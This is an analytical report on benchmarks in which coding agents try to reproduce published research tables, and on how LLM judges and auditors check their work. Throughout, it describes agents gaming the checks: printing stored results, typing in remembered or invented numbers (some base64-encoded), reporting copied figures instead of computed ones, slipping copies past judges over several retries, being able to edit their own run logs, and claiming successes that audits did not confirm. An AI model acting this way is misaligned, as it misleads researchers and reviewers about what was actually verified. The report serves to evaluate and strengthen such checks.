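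Kohler and colleagues call their task reproduction because the agents use the original data. In ACM's terms it is closer to replication, since the agents write the analysis independently. An independent analysis can reveal problems that rerunning the original code cannot, such as a detail missing from the paper or an error in the script. But a conference reviewer checking whether an artifact produces the paper's table still has to run the artifact.

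The method also suits some fields better than others. An agent can often rebuild a regression from a good description and a dataset. But the Unimocg table reports results from the authors' own call-graph software, and an agent that wrote a new version of that software would be measuring a different program.

### Is it feasible to block every route?

Baek and Pradel conclude from the variety of copying strategies that preventing each specific type is "infeasible", and rely on their method judge instead. This seems too strong, because deleting checked-in results, clearing notebooks, withholding the paper and blocking web searches would together have blocked every source that agents copied from in their sample. An agent that lost only one source, though, might have switched to another.

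Their conclusion is more convincing for a tool that has to work on any new artifact, because nobody has yet separated that artifact's raw data from its finished results, and an automatic cleanup could easily delete files the experiment needs. Even then, clearing notebook output and restricting web access are worth doing, because they take little effort and leave the original code and data intact.

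Blocking access also doesn't stop agents from inventing numbers, as some did in the study by Liu and colleagues even though their prompts hid the results. Kohler and colleagues still check their runs for forbidden files and typed-in results, although their agents have little to copy from.

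## How do judges tell a copied number from a computed one?

A matching number does not show how an agent got it, so Baek and Pradel have a language model read the finished script to find out where its numbers come from. Other researchers audit the whole run, including the commands the agent typed, the files it opened and the output it got.

### Reading the finished script

After a script passes the output judge, Artisan calls GPT-5 mini as a method judge. The model reads the script and labels it a full reproduction, a last-mile reproduction or a copy of existing results. Artisan accepts either kind of reproduction, but if the model labels the script a copy, Artisan prompts the agent to find a more complete method.

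When Baek and Pradel ran their test without this judge, the number of copying scripts rose from 2 to 21. Full reproductions fell from 24 to 9, but last-mile reproductions fell only from 20 to 18. So after the judge rejects a copy, the agent often seems to run the whole experiment, although a last-mile script would also pass. The judge added about 2 cents to the average cost of a table and 16 minutes to the average running time. Most of that time presumably went into experiments the agent would otherwise have skipped.

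Baek and Pradel measured the judge's accuracy on 90 scripts whose method they already knew: 60 reference scripts of their own and 30 copying scripts that agents had written.

| True method | Judge says full | Judge says last-mile | Judge says copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reproduction (30 scripts) | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Last-mile reproduction (30 scripts) | 11 | 18 | 1 |
| Copied results (30 scripts) | 0 | 3 | 27 |

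The judge classified 73 of the 90 scripts correctly (81%). It did better at deciding whether to accept a script, the decision that matters most for Artisan. It got 85 of those 90 decisions right, rejecting 27 of the 30 copies and wrongly rejecting only 2 of the 60 valid scripts.

The judge's most common mistake was to call a last-mile script a full reproduction, which happened with 11 of 30. Artisan accepts both, so the mistake does not change the outcome, but it makes the judge unreliable for determining how much of an experiment a script repeats. The mistake probably occurs because a script can call the authors' program without showing whether that program runs the experiment or reads stored results. Baek and Pradel classified every matching script by hand for their published results rather than rely on the judge.

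In this test, the judge missed three copies and labeled all of them "last-mile" reproductions. They were among 22 scripts with that label, and none of the scripts labeled "full" were copies. Somebody with time to read only a few accepted scripts should therefore start with the last-mile ones.

The judge may do worse in practice. Baek and Pradel wrote the 60 valid scripts themselves, and an agent's scripts could be messier and harder to follow. Some of the 30 copies also date from when they were developing Artisan, so those may resemble the copies the judge was designed to catch.

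### How many copies get past the judge?

The following two estimates are this report's own. First, suppose the judge had read only once each of the 48 matching scripts from the run without a judge. Of those scripts, 21 were copies. With a miss rate of 10%, the judge would accept about 2 of the copies. It would also wrongly reject about 1 of the 27 valid scripts, so it would accept about 28 scripts in total. A user who picked one of these at random would have a 7% chance of getting a copy, down from 44% without the judge.

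But Artisan lets the agent try again. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of passing, an agent that submits five copies has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one accepted. The 10% is uncertain because it comes from three misses in 30. A 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 3% to 26%, which gives a 16% to 77% chance over five attempts.

The attempts are unlikely to be independent. A judge that rejects a script for printing a summary file will probably reject a slightly reworded version too, so five similar attempts may be little more likely to pass than one. An agent could also get better at hiding the copying, because it can infer from each rejection that its numbers were right and its method was the problem.

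Even with the judge in place, 2 of Artisan's 46 matching final scripts were copies when the agent used GPT-5.1, 6 of 30 with GPT-5 mini, and 9 of 44 with GPT-5.1 but no format tool. The judge may have accepted some of these copies. In other cases, the agent may have run out of steps after the judge rejected its last script. Baek and Pradel do not separate the two cases, but the difference matters to a user because Artisan can label a rejected script, while an accepted copy looks like a success.

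A simple precaution would be to tell the user how many earlier scripts from the same run were rejected as copies by the judge. A script accepted after four such rejections deserves a closer look than one accepted on the first try.

### Running the script again with something changed

One of the judge's wrong rejections was a script for Table 3 of the study by Zid and colleagues on Python constructs. The script starts the authors' container, runs their R program, and then uses `cat` to print `Table-3-RQ1-lambda.txt` from the `results` folder. The R program had just created that file, so this was a full reproduction. The judge thought the authors had stored the file in the artifact, so it called the script a copy.

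The script runs an R program and then prints a results file. If the R program saved its results somewhere else, or crashed before replacing an old version of the file, the script would print the old file and the number would be copied. The judge cannot run anything to check for this, so it has to guess from clues such as the folder's name.

Running the script under changed conditions would give a clearer answer. In the Zid case, somebody could delete `Table-3-RQ1-lambda.txt` before the run and see whether it comes back. A second test is to alter the data that goes into the experiment, for example by removing some of the participants, and see whether the table changes. Different kinds of script should react differently:

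| Change before the run | Script prints a stored table | Script contains typed-in numbers | Last-mile script | Full reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the stored table | Fails | Same output | Same output | Same output |
| Alter the stored raw results | Same output | Same output | Different output | Same output |
| Alter the experiment's input | Same output | Same output | Same output | Different output |

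Typed-in numbers stay the same whatever happens to the artifact, whether the agent wrote them openly or encoded them in base64. Altering the stored raw results affects a last-mile script but not a full reproduction, which generates new ones. Tests that alter the artifact could therefore also correct the judge's most common mistake, which is confusing last-mile scripts with full reproductions.

Baek and Pradel do not report trying either test. They suggest a more capable judge, such as a separate agent, which could presumably run such tests. Artisan already has much of what the tests need, because its output judge runs every submitted script in a fresh container. One more run after acceptance would usually be practical, since half of Artisan's runs with GPT-5.1 took less than 28 minutes in total, although the longest took just over eight hours.

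The tests have some practical problems. Somebody has to work out which file holds the stored table, although software that records which files a script opens would narrow the search. The effect of a small change to the input may disappear when the program rounds its results, and a large change may crash the program. Some cells that the script does compute stay the same, such as the number of projects in a study when only the contents of one project changed. If the script relies on Artisan's format tool, the tool could misread the changed log.

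A script can also compute most of its table but have two or three cells typed in. The tester would therefore have to check each cell and investigate any that stay the same after every change that should affect them.

### Tracing a number through the run

An agent in RECLAIM ends its run with a report that lists its measurements and the files that are supposed to support each one. Salunkhe and colleagues give this report, the logs and the saved files to an auditor, the language model Claude Sonnet 5. They instruct it to treat the report as a set of unverified claims and to trace every number to the command that produced it. The auditor also checks whether the agent used the right settings and test data and ran the experiment at full scale.

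If the auditor can't tell from the logs whether the agent computed a number, it can write a short program to recompute that number from the saved outputs. For example, if the agent saved a classifier's prediction for every test image, the auditor can count the correct ones and compare the result with the reported accuracy. The auditor does not rerun the experiment, and each of its commands can run for at most 60 seconds. It can add new files to the run's folder but cannot overwrite the agent's files.

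The auditor then gives the run a score from 0 to 10, which determines the verdict:

| Score | Verdict | Typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Reproduced | Right experiment, result within the tolerance |
| 6–7 | Partial | Right experiment, result outside the tolerance |
| 2–5 | Not reproduced | Experiment failed, stopped early or differed substantially |
| 1 | Unverifiable | No evidence that the code ran |
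| 0 | Disqualified | Reported number does not come from where it should |

The auditor records each problem it finds as a flag of low, medium or high severity. A number copied from the paper or typed in as a constant gets a high flag. If any flag is high, ordinary code sets the score to zero, whatever score the auditor proposed. The code also reduces a score of 6 or more to 1 if the auditor found no evidence that the agent's code ran. These rules are useful because a language model might otherwise give a high score to a run with a copied number when the rest of the run looks competent.

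The auditor raised 641 flags, but only 53 runs had a high-severity flag, and not all of those runs involved copying. A run can also score zero because the agent tested the wrong released model. The auditor disqualified another run after the agent could not install a package and used a substitute it had not checked. The number of disqualified runs is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents cheat.

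The audit depends on an accurate record, and RECLAIM does not fully protect it. The agent can write to the folder that contains its own command log and transcript, and no check would detect an edit. Salunkhe and colleagues tell the auditor to distrust these files too, but that does not help much without a clean copy for comparison. Saving a second copy of the log where the agent cannot reach it would be an easy fix.

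Kohler and colleagues, who bar their agents from seeing the paper, its results or its code, split the work between two audits. The first checks whether an agent opened anything forbidden. A simple program extracts every full file path and web address from the log and sorts the paths into allowed and forbidden. GPT-5.4-mini then reads the log for signs that the agent looked up results outside the workspace, read the paper or read the original code. For each suspected breach, it must give the relevant lines, a severity and its confidence.

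The simple program always gives the same answer for the same log, but it can miss a file that the agent opened through a relative path such as `../paper.pdf`. The language model can recognize such a case from context, but Kohler and colleagues found that it also flags innocent behavior. They therefore inspected the severe cases by hand and reran those with a confirmed breach.

In their second audit, GPT-5.4-mini reads all the Python scripts from a run and searches for typed-in results, meaning numbers that end up in the table without any calculation connecting them to the data. This is much like Artisan's method judge. It can catch a coefficient that a model remembers from its training and types in, which the access audit misses because the log contains no forbidden file. The access audit is the one that can catch a script that reads a forbidden results file, since that script contains no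 typed-in numbers.

This audit rated 293 runs as clean and 42 as not clean. The clean runs averaged 3.03 and the others 2.55, on a scale from 1 (an E) to 5 (an A). Artisan's copying scripts match the paper perfectly, so the lower grades here suggest that most of the typed-in numbers were guesses or placeholders rather than copies. Difficult papers could also explain the difference, because an agent that cannot get an analysis to work is more likely both to type in numbers and to get a bad grade. Kohler and colleagues caution that the comparison does not show how typed-in numbers affected any particular run.

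### Running the experiment and reporting another number

An agent can run the experiment and still report a number copied from elsewhere. RECLAIM has a label for runs in which the agent performs the right experiment, gets a result outside the tolerance, finds a better number in the authors' files and reports that instead. An auditor can notice this because the log and the report contain different values, but would miss it by checking only whether the experiment had finished.

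Nadgir and colleagues looked for similar behavior when they revised CORE-Bench. They used Docent, a tool that has a language model search agents' logs for behavior described in a rubric. For answers the grader had marked wrong, the model checked whether the agent had in fact solved the task, and for those marked right, whether it had really reproduced the paper and done the correct final calculation. For every task, they also checked whether an agent could get the answer by reading an existing file or doing something trivial, such as counting rows. They then read the logs of all wrong answers and all flagged tasks themselves.

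Asking about the reproduction and the final calculation separately was useful because an agent can run all the code correctly and then take its answer from an old file. Nadgir and colleagues treated this kind of copying as a flaw in the task, since the task had allowed it. That makes sense when repairing a benchmark, but a reviewer checking whether a particular run is sound needs a verdict on the run.

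An agent can also compute a number that matches the paper but is still wrong. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that got almost exactly the published value but calculated it on a different subset of the data from the one the claim was about, so the match was weak evidence for the claim. Artisan's method judge would be unlikely to notice this error, because a script that uses the wrong subset still loads data and computes a result from it.

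The AutoMat benchmark has a better chance of telling a copied number from a computed one because its evaluator has expert instructions for doing the work. AutoMat contains 85 claims from materials science papers. For each claim, experts wrote a step-by-step procedure using information from the paper's authors, and the agent being tested never sees it. After the run, an evaluator agent receives the procedure, the paper, the log and all the files. It can open files and use tools, and it rates the run from 1 to 5 overall and on five separate aspects, including whether the method was faithful and the result accurate. A rating of 4 or 5 counts as a success.

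The evaluator also labels what went wrong. One label, "circular reasoning", presumably covers agents that use the paper's claim as evidence for itself. The evaluator gave it to 22% of runs by Claude Code with the model Kimi K2.5, and to 5% to 9% of runs in the other four settings. Experts and the evaluator agreed only moderately on these labels, so small differences between agents mean little, but the gap between Kimi and the rest is large.

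Writing an expert procedure for every claim is a lot of work, and nobody has one for a paper that has just arrived at a conference. A reviewer there has to choose among cheaper checks, and these detect different things. The following comparison is this report's assessment:

| How the agent got the number | Reading the final script | Auditing the run | Rerunning with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed a stored results file | Usually visible | Visible | Visible |
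| Typed in a number it remembered | Usually visible | Visible, but not as a forbidden file | Visible |
| Ran the program, then printed an old file | Easy to miss | Visible if the record shows when each file changed | Visible |
| Adjusted a computed cell until it matched | Can look like a repair | Visible in earlier submissions | Easy to miss |
| Computed it on the wrong data | Visible only if the judge knows the right data | Visible only if the auditor knows the right data | Not visible |

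Changing the input doesn't expose a table cell whose value was computed and then adjusted, because the value still changes with the input. A script that adds 2 to its result might compute 44 from the altered data and print 46. Artisan could easily improve its method judge by showing it every script the agent submitted, not only the last one.

A full audit takes more work than reading a script, because a RECLAIM run can involve hundreds of rounds of commands and output. But a script can leave out the most revealing part of the run. Doing both is reasonable for an important result.

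### How well do the auditors agree with people?

Salunkhe and colleagues had three people grade all 396 RECLAIM runs that started, with one person grading each run using the same rubric and without seeing the auditor's score. The auditor's verdicts on whether a run had reproduced its target agreed with the human graders' verdicts with an F1 score of 0.82. F1 is twice the number of runs that both sides called reproduced, divided by the total number of "reproduced" verdicts from both sides. It would be 1 if they agreed on every run.

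The auditor called 73 runs reproduced. By this report's calculation, its F1 of 0.82 against the human graders is possible if they accepted about 51 of those runs and no others, or if they accepted all 73 and about 32 more. The human graders' reproduction rate could therefore be anywhere from roughly 13% to 26%, compared with the auditor's 18%. Each run had only one human grader, so there is also no way to tell how often two people would have disagreed.

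For AutoMat, Huang and colleagues compared the evaluator's ratings with those of experts on 40 runs. The experts saw neither the agent's conclusions nor the evaluator's ratings. Weighted kappa was 0.69, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On a five-point scale, the two ratings were within one point of each other in 32 runs and at least two points apart in the other 8. The evaluator was slightly stricter than the experts. This agreement is good enough for comparing agents across many runs, but less so for judging a single run, where even a one-point difference can turn a success into a failure.

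Both figures measure agreement about the quality or success of a run, not how often these evaluators notice a copied number. If copies are rare, an evaluator could do well on both and still miss most of them. Artisan's 27 out of 30 is a more direct measurement, though the sample is small.

People who rely on logs also miss things. Nadgir and colleagues used the same kind of log analysis to build a companion set of CORE-Bench tasks from other fields. They had 24 tasks after a first round of removals, edits and additions. They then examined wrong answers from 12 more agent runs, found further errors and removed another five tasks. Some problems appear only when a particular agent takes a particular route, so a clean log from one agent does not rule out shortcuts that another might find.

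### Where does last-mile work become copying?

Artisan's judge misclassified 17 scripts, and 16 of them were either last-mile scripts or other scripts that it mistook for last-mile ones. Some scripts were also hard for a person to classify, and Artisan's first author discussed the ambiguous ones with a senior colleague when he classified scripts by hand.

Researchers also differ on how much of a result an agent must compute itself. The CORE-Bench rubric treats it as a shortcut when an agent filters a stored file and counts the remaining rows, while Artisan could accept such a script as last-mile if the paper's own analysis did the same. In RECLAIM, an agent can get full credit for reproducing a result by testing a model that the paper's authors trained and released, which skips the training, usually the most expensive part. AutoMat includes tasks in which the agent starts from finished simulation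 output and only has to interpret it. Agents succeeded on 36% to 45% of these, so starting from stored results does not always make the work easy.

Each of these choices is defensible. A released model is part of the published work, and somebody who wants to use it needs to know whether it performs as reported. But a success in one benchmark may count as a shortcut in another, so comparing the two benchmarks' success rates without checking their rules can be misleading.

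A small experiment could make the line between analysis and copying less arbitrary. Suppose a script reads a file of stored results, and a tester changes one number in the file from 47 to 57 and reruns the script. If 57 appears in the table and nothing else changes, the script probably only copied that number. If an average rises from 12.3 to 12.4 and a p-value changes too, the script is doing some analysis. Many tables would give a mixed result because they combine counts copied from the file with percentages the script calculates.

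Somebody would still have to decide whether adding up a column is enough analysis to count as computing the number. Benchmark makers could leave part of that decision to readers by listing the stored files each accepted script starts from. A reader who accepts raw logs but not a summary file as a starting point could then recount the successes.

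## How often do agents succeed when copying does not count?

With GPT-5.1, Artisan produced acceptable scripts for 44 of the 60 tables in its benchmark, Artisan-Bench. Of these, 24 were full reproductions and 20 were last-mile ones. Baek and Pradel classified every script with matching numbers by hand, so copies do not inflate this figure. Their choice of tables probably raises it, because they kept only tables they could reproduce themselves.

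### From 114 papers to 60 tables

Baek and Pradel started with 114 papers from four software engineering conferences held in 2024. Every paper had both the Artifacts Available and the Reusable badge. They then removed most of them:

| Reason for removing papers | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of Docker in the artifact | 42 | 72 |
| Dependence on a non-public service, such as OpenAI's models | 9 | 63 |
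| Need for a graphics processor (GPU) or other special hardware | 19 | 44 |
| Reported running time too long | 12 | 32 |
| No table reproduced by hand within eight hours | 9 | 23 |

The first four filters relied mostly on searches for words such as "docker", "openai", "cuda" and "hour". These filters keep the benchmark cheap to run, but they leave out studies that train large neural networks, call commercial models or run for days. Of the 72 papers that mentioned Docker, 26 dropped out because they needed special hardware or an OpenAI model.

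The last filter shows how hard the work is for a person. An experienced researcher spent up to eight hours on each of the remaining 32 papers. For nine of them, the researcher could not reproduce any table, although reviewers had judged all nine artifacts reusable. Six lacked data or scripts, two gave results that varied between runs, and one depended on a Docker container that nobody could download.

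The 23 remaining papers contain 89 tables, of which 21 describe the method or experimental setup and report no results. Baek and Pradel dropped another eight: six that they could not reproduce, one that needed 400 GB of memory and one whose results all varied. Counting those eight as failures would lower Artisan's success rate from 73% to 65%. For 15 of the 60 tables left, the task covers only the part that Baek and Pradel could reproduce.

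### Results by agent and model

This table shows how many of the 60 tables each agent acceptably reproduced:

| Agent | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artisan | 44 | 24 | 19 |
| mini-swe-agent | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenHands | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-agent | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Even with its weakest model, Artisan beat every general agent using the strongest model. Many of the general agents' scripts never ran. With GPT-5.1, 30 of SWE-agent's scripts and 27 of OpenHands's were missing from the expected place or had a syntax error.

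Artisan's average run with GPT-5.1 took 48 minutes and cost $0.45. The median full reproduction took 20 minutes and cost $0.32, while the median run that ended in mismatched results took 50 minutes and cost $0.67. A user could reasonably become suspicious of a run that has cost $0.70 without producing an accepted script.

### The ten tables that no agent reproduced

Baek and Pradel attribute five of these failures to stored results that the released files no longer produce. Three of the five tables come from Bouzenia and Pradel's study with the outdated notebooks, and two come from a paper on NPETest, a tool that generates tests for Java programs. The agents used a stored number instead of their own result, which is a different problem from being unable to run the software.

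On four other tables, Artisan reached its limit of 30 steps. In those runs, it spent 55% of its steps, or about 16 per table, searching and reading files without running the experiment. The tenth table is for AXA, whose counting script contains small errors that the agents could not repair.

Artisan with GPT-5.1 failed on 16 tables, and some other agent or model succeeded on six of them. Each combination of agent and model had only one attempt per table, so repeated attempts would probably raise Artisan's total.

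### Is Artisan three times as good as an ordinary agent?

Baek and Pradel report that Artisan reproduced 44 tables, 3.14 times as many as the 14 reproduced by mini-swe-agent, the best general agent. But Artisan could submit a script, learn from an output judge which cells were right, and try again, while mini-swe-agent had no judge and its run ended at the first submission. Without the output judge, Artisan reproduced 27 tables, 1.9 times as many as mini-swe-agent.

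The general agents also lacked the masked table. They could find the original table in the paper, but the masked version shows the exact layout the output judge expects and, for the 15 partial tables, which part to reproduce. Some of mini-swe-agent's 22 mismatches could therefore be correct numbers in the wrong layout, or a complete table when the task covered only half of it.

Copying also accounts for some of the gap. Including copies, Artisan matched 46 tables, about 1.8 times as many as mini-swe-agent's 26. Mini-swe-agent might have reproduced some of its 12 copied tables properly if a judge had rejected the copies.

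Artisan also had an advantage on Artisan-Bench because Baek and Pradel developed it alongside the benchmark, used early results to decide what to add to it, and did not set aside unseen papers for a final test. The format tool and the download helper solve problems that should occur in any artifact, so I expect much of the improvement to carry over to other papers, but tables from the 2025 conferences would have been a better test.

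Artisan's 44 out of 60 is still a reasonable measure of it as a tool, since anyone who checks a published table has the published numbers, and using them inside a judge is a sensible design. It also saves money. Mini-swe-agent was cheaper per run, but it cost $1.11 for each table it reproduced, against 61 cents for Artisan. However, the factor of 3.14 is weak evidence of how much better Artisan's agent is at running research software. Measuring that would require giving mini-swe-agent the masked table and the same feedback.

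### Why scores range from 0% to 100%

Other benchmarks give very different success rates:

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Best agent tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artisan-Bench | Paper, artifact, masked table, feedback | Every number matches and the script is not a copy | Artisan, GPT-5.1 | 73% of 60 tables |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Code, data, README | Correct answers about the output | CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% of 39 tasks |
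| SocSci-Repro-Bench | Anonymized code and data | Correct answer | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.4% of 221 tasks |
| RECLAIM, everything released | Paper, code, data, trained model | Result within tolerance, confirmed by an audit | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% of 34 papers |
| RECLAIM, no trained model | Paper, code, data | Same | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% of 33 papers |
| RECLAIM, no code | Paper, data | Same | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% of 33 papers |
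| AutoMat | Claim, paper, sometimes code or data | Rating of at least 4 out of 5 | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% of 85 claims |
| PRBench | Paper only | Above 90% on all four scores | Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 0% of 30 tasks |
| REPRO-Bench | Paper, code, data | Same 1–4 rating as human experts | PaperRepro, GPT-4o | 44.6% of 112 papers |

**Released code** makes the biggest difference. In RECLAIM, every agent did worst on papers without it. Huang and colleagues found the same in materials science. Agents succeeded on 37% to 71% of claims that came with essential code, models or data, but on almost none that they had to reconstruct from the paper. The exception was Claude Code with Opus 4.6. An agent without code has to guess settings the paper leaves out, and it can easily build the wrong thing. In 63 of RECLAIM's 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked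 any part of it against the paper's numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues report that successful agents did this check before they spent computing time.

All the papers in RECLAIM come from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. RECLAIM has almost equal numbers of papers in its three groups, but papers without code are much less common at the conference. Weighting DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results by how common each kind of release is at NeurIPS gives a success rate of about 30%.

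The choice of papers also affects success rates. People had already reproduced almost all the results in CORE-Bench and SocSci-Repro-Bench, so a perfect score is possible. For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the authors' files existed, but nobody checked that those files lead to the published numbers. Some failures on RECLAIM may therefore be due to the papers rather than the agents. For seven papers, the released model or its configuration file states a different setting from the one in the paper.

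**The unit of success** can change an agent's score even when its work stays the same. Claude Code answered 93.4% of the questions in SocSci-Repro-Bench correctly, but it got every question right for only 78.0% of the papers. Alizadeh and colleagues report that Codex scored 62.1% by question and 35.8% by paper. In Artisan-Bench, one wrong cell fails the whole table.

Partial credit overstates how often agents succeed. Qiu and colleagues report a mean score of 34% for Codex on PRBench, although it reproduced none of the papers. The mean combines scores of 78% for understanding the method, 92% for following instructions, 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data.

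After Zhang and colleagues corrected errors in REPRO-Bench, PaperRepro's ratings agreed with the human ratings for 50.9% of papers. A program that always answered "4", the top rating, would agree on 45.5%, because 51 of the 112 papers have that rating. PaperRepro's rating therefore adds little, though its files and logs may still be useful to a reviewer.

### The same model in different scaffolds

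The team behind CORE-Bench declared its hard level solved in December 2025. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code. Correcting the grading by hand raised the Claude Code score to 95%. On the leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard*, the Claude Code run cost $87 for the whole test, compared with $412 for the best earlier run in CORE-Agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1 and scored 51%.

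Scores depend on the combination of model and scaffold. Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, which had seemed to limit Opus 4.5. On the corrected version 1.1, Opus 4.6 got its perfect score in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex at the same reasoning setting.

One reason may be how the scaffold leads an agent to deal with broken code. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they fixed the specific cause of a problem and 67.8% of the time when they abandoned the authors' code and wrote their own. The gap was just as large on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, so it probably isn't explained by agents rewriting code only on harder tasks. Codex used direct fixes 82% of the time and CORE-Agent 49%. RECLAIM found a similar pattern, in which 58 of 73 successful runs used the authors' main program, compared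 with 160 of 299 failed ones.

An agent that can run code also does better than a model that only sees error messages. Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, broke the R code of five reproducible studies in 130 ways. Models that received the script and its error log, sometimes with the paper and other files, restored the original results in 31% to 79% of cases, depending on the difficulty and the amount of context. Agents working directly in the files restored them in 69% to 96% of cases. The agents' container also held the correct outputs for the final check, so copying is ruled out only if the agents could not read those outputs.

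The choice of benchmark can reverse the order of two agents. GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex scored 97.4% on CORE-Bench v1.1, ahead of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code at 92.3%. On SocSci-Repro-Bench, Codex scored 62.1% and Claude Code scored 93.4%. CORE-Bench's packages come from CodeOcean, which requires authors to supply a working environment, while many of the social science packages were missing libraries and used file paths from the author's computer. Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the questions on SocSci-Repro-Bench.

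Codex may also have given up too easily. When Alizadeh and colleagues supplied the paper and urged the agents to look for results close to the published ones, Codex left only 0.5% of questions unanswered and its accuracy rose to 74.1%. Some of that gain could come from copying, but some could come from Codex attempting questions it had previously given up on.

### Which scores are out of date?

All of these scores come from models weaker than the best available in December 2026. PaperRepro used the oldest, GPT-4o, which is from 2024. Artisan's best result used a version of GPT-5.1 from November 2025. The top scores on CORE-Bench v1.1, SocSci-Repro-Bench, AutoMat and PRBench come from models of early 2026. RECLAIM is from September 2026, but Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so its 41% did not reflect the strongest models even at the time.

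Artisan would probably do better with newer models. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.1 failed 5 of 39 tasks in Codex, while GPT-5.4 failed only one at its higher reasoning settings. Scores on Artisan-Bench might improve more slowly, since a better model could still rely on an outdated notebook.

More recent tests suggest that agents still struggle with the difficult kinds of reproduction. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier agents in October 2026 on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The agents had to turn published claims into working experiments and produce evidence that others could check. The best agent earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks. On 71 of the tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction. Agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but they did worst at validating the results.

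In the summer of 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers accepted at ICML, a machine learning conference. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that an automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every examined claim in 266, or 12%. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. These rates depend on the papers, the people and the time available as well as the agents, so they are not a benchmark score. But they give a better idea of what happens when nobody has removed the difficult papers.

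Better artifacts can also make up for weaker models. *ReproBridge* (November 2026) had one agent turn a paper's raw code into a cleaner package, which other agents then used to try to reproduce the results. A run counted as successful only if the numbers matched and an audit found no violation. The cleaner packages raised the success rate of every model tested and shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 21.6 percentage points to 3.9.

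### Claimed and confirmed reproductions

A user without a benchmark's answer key may have only the agent's own report to go by. In RECLAIM, agents claimed success in 128 runs, and the audit did not confirm at least 63 of those claims. The audit confirmed 73 reproductions in total, but agents had not claimed all of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 successes and the audit confirmed 27, so at least eight confirmed reproductions had no matching claim, and at most 65 of the 128 claims were confirmed.

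On CORE-Bench v1.1, by contrast, agents were underconfident. When Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were in their answers, the average was 32%, although 93% of their attempts succeeded. The agents were less confident when more commands had produced errors, but those errors did not predict failure, because research code often produces errors on the way to a correct result.

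Checking also costs little compared with some experiments. RECLAIM's runs cost $66 per confirmed reproduction, mostly for GPU time, and someone who has paid for those runs has little reason to skip the check to save money.

### How much time does an agent save a person?

Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized experiment on this question. Five of the researchers, all with a master's degree in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine learning and social science papers. Each person worked on five papers alone and on five with Codex running GPT-5.4, for a total of 50 sessions. People working alone could search the web but not use AI.

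Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The real difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with it did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work after a person started it. That person could do something else in the meantime, so session length may understate the labor saved.

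The result is statistically significant, but five people are a small sample. They also co-authored the study and knew when they were using the agent. The machine learning papers had all won awards, and every experiment had an estimated computing time under 45 minutes, so older or slower artifacts could give a different result.

The experiment measured speed, not correctness, because nobody had verified in advance what the authors' code should produce. The agent also had access to each paper's printed result. Anyone who needs to know that the agent computed a number rather than copied it would have to read its script or log, which could take up part of the time saved.

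## When the script and the paper disagree, which is wrong?

When a reproduction script prints a different number from the paper, the mistake may be in the agent's work, the paper, or the artifact. While working on Artisan, Baek and Pradel found 20 tables whose printed numbers differ from those that an apparently sound script produces from the authors' files. The tables come from 13 of the 23 papers they used, all of which hold the Reusable badge. None of the artifacts included a warning about the differences.

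| Cause | Tables | Differing numbers | Example from a paper | Same number from the artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The released artifact differs from the one the authors used | 9 | 96 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Somebody copied a number into the paper incorrectly | 5 | 19 | 28 | 29 |
| Somebody rounded a number incorrectly | 4 | 4 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| The artifact contains a fault | 2 | 3 | 1,701 | 1,543 |

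Baek and Pradel reported all but the rounding errors to the papers' authors, who confirmed 14 of the 16 cases. The two unconfirmed cases are suspected copying mistakes. Authors have already fixed the two faulty artifacts and plan to correct a table in each of three papers.

In the largest group, the printed numbers could still be right. The authors may have computed them correctly with files they later changed or never released, but nobody else can check this with the public artifact.

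It is unclear how much Artisan contributed to these discoveries. For 8 of the 20 tables in the final tests, no agent produced an acceptable script, even though Baek and Pradel had corrected the targets. They also reproduced tables by hand while building the benchmark, and they say a human expert still has to decide whether there is an error and where it lies.

### A wrong digit, an enormous number and a faulty script

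A study by Nam and colleagues on using a language model to help people understand code reports 1.15 in a table where the artifact gives 0.15. The authors confirmed that the table is wrong. An agent that ran the analysis correctly would get 0.15, and Artisan's mask would not reveal the discrepancy because `?.??` fits both numbers.

The largest discrepancy is in a paper by Eder and Winter on test interference, in which one software test affects the result of another. The paper prints 8.13 × 10^285960, while the artifact gives 8.58 × 10^506. The smaller number equals 256!, the number of orders in which 256 tests can run. There are 256 × 255 = 65,280 ordered pairs of 256 tests, and the factorial of 65,280 is about 8.14 × 10^285960, very close to the printed number. Somebody may have taken the factorial of the number of pairs instead of the number of tests, but this is a guess from the arithmetic,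 and Baek and Pradel class the case as a transcription error.

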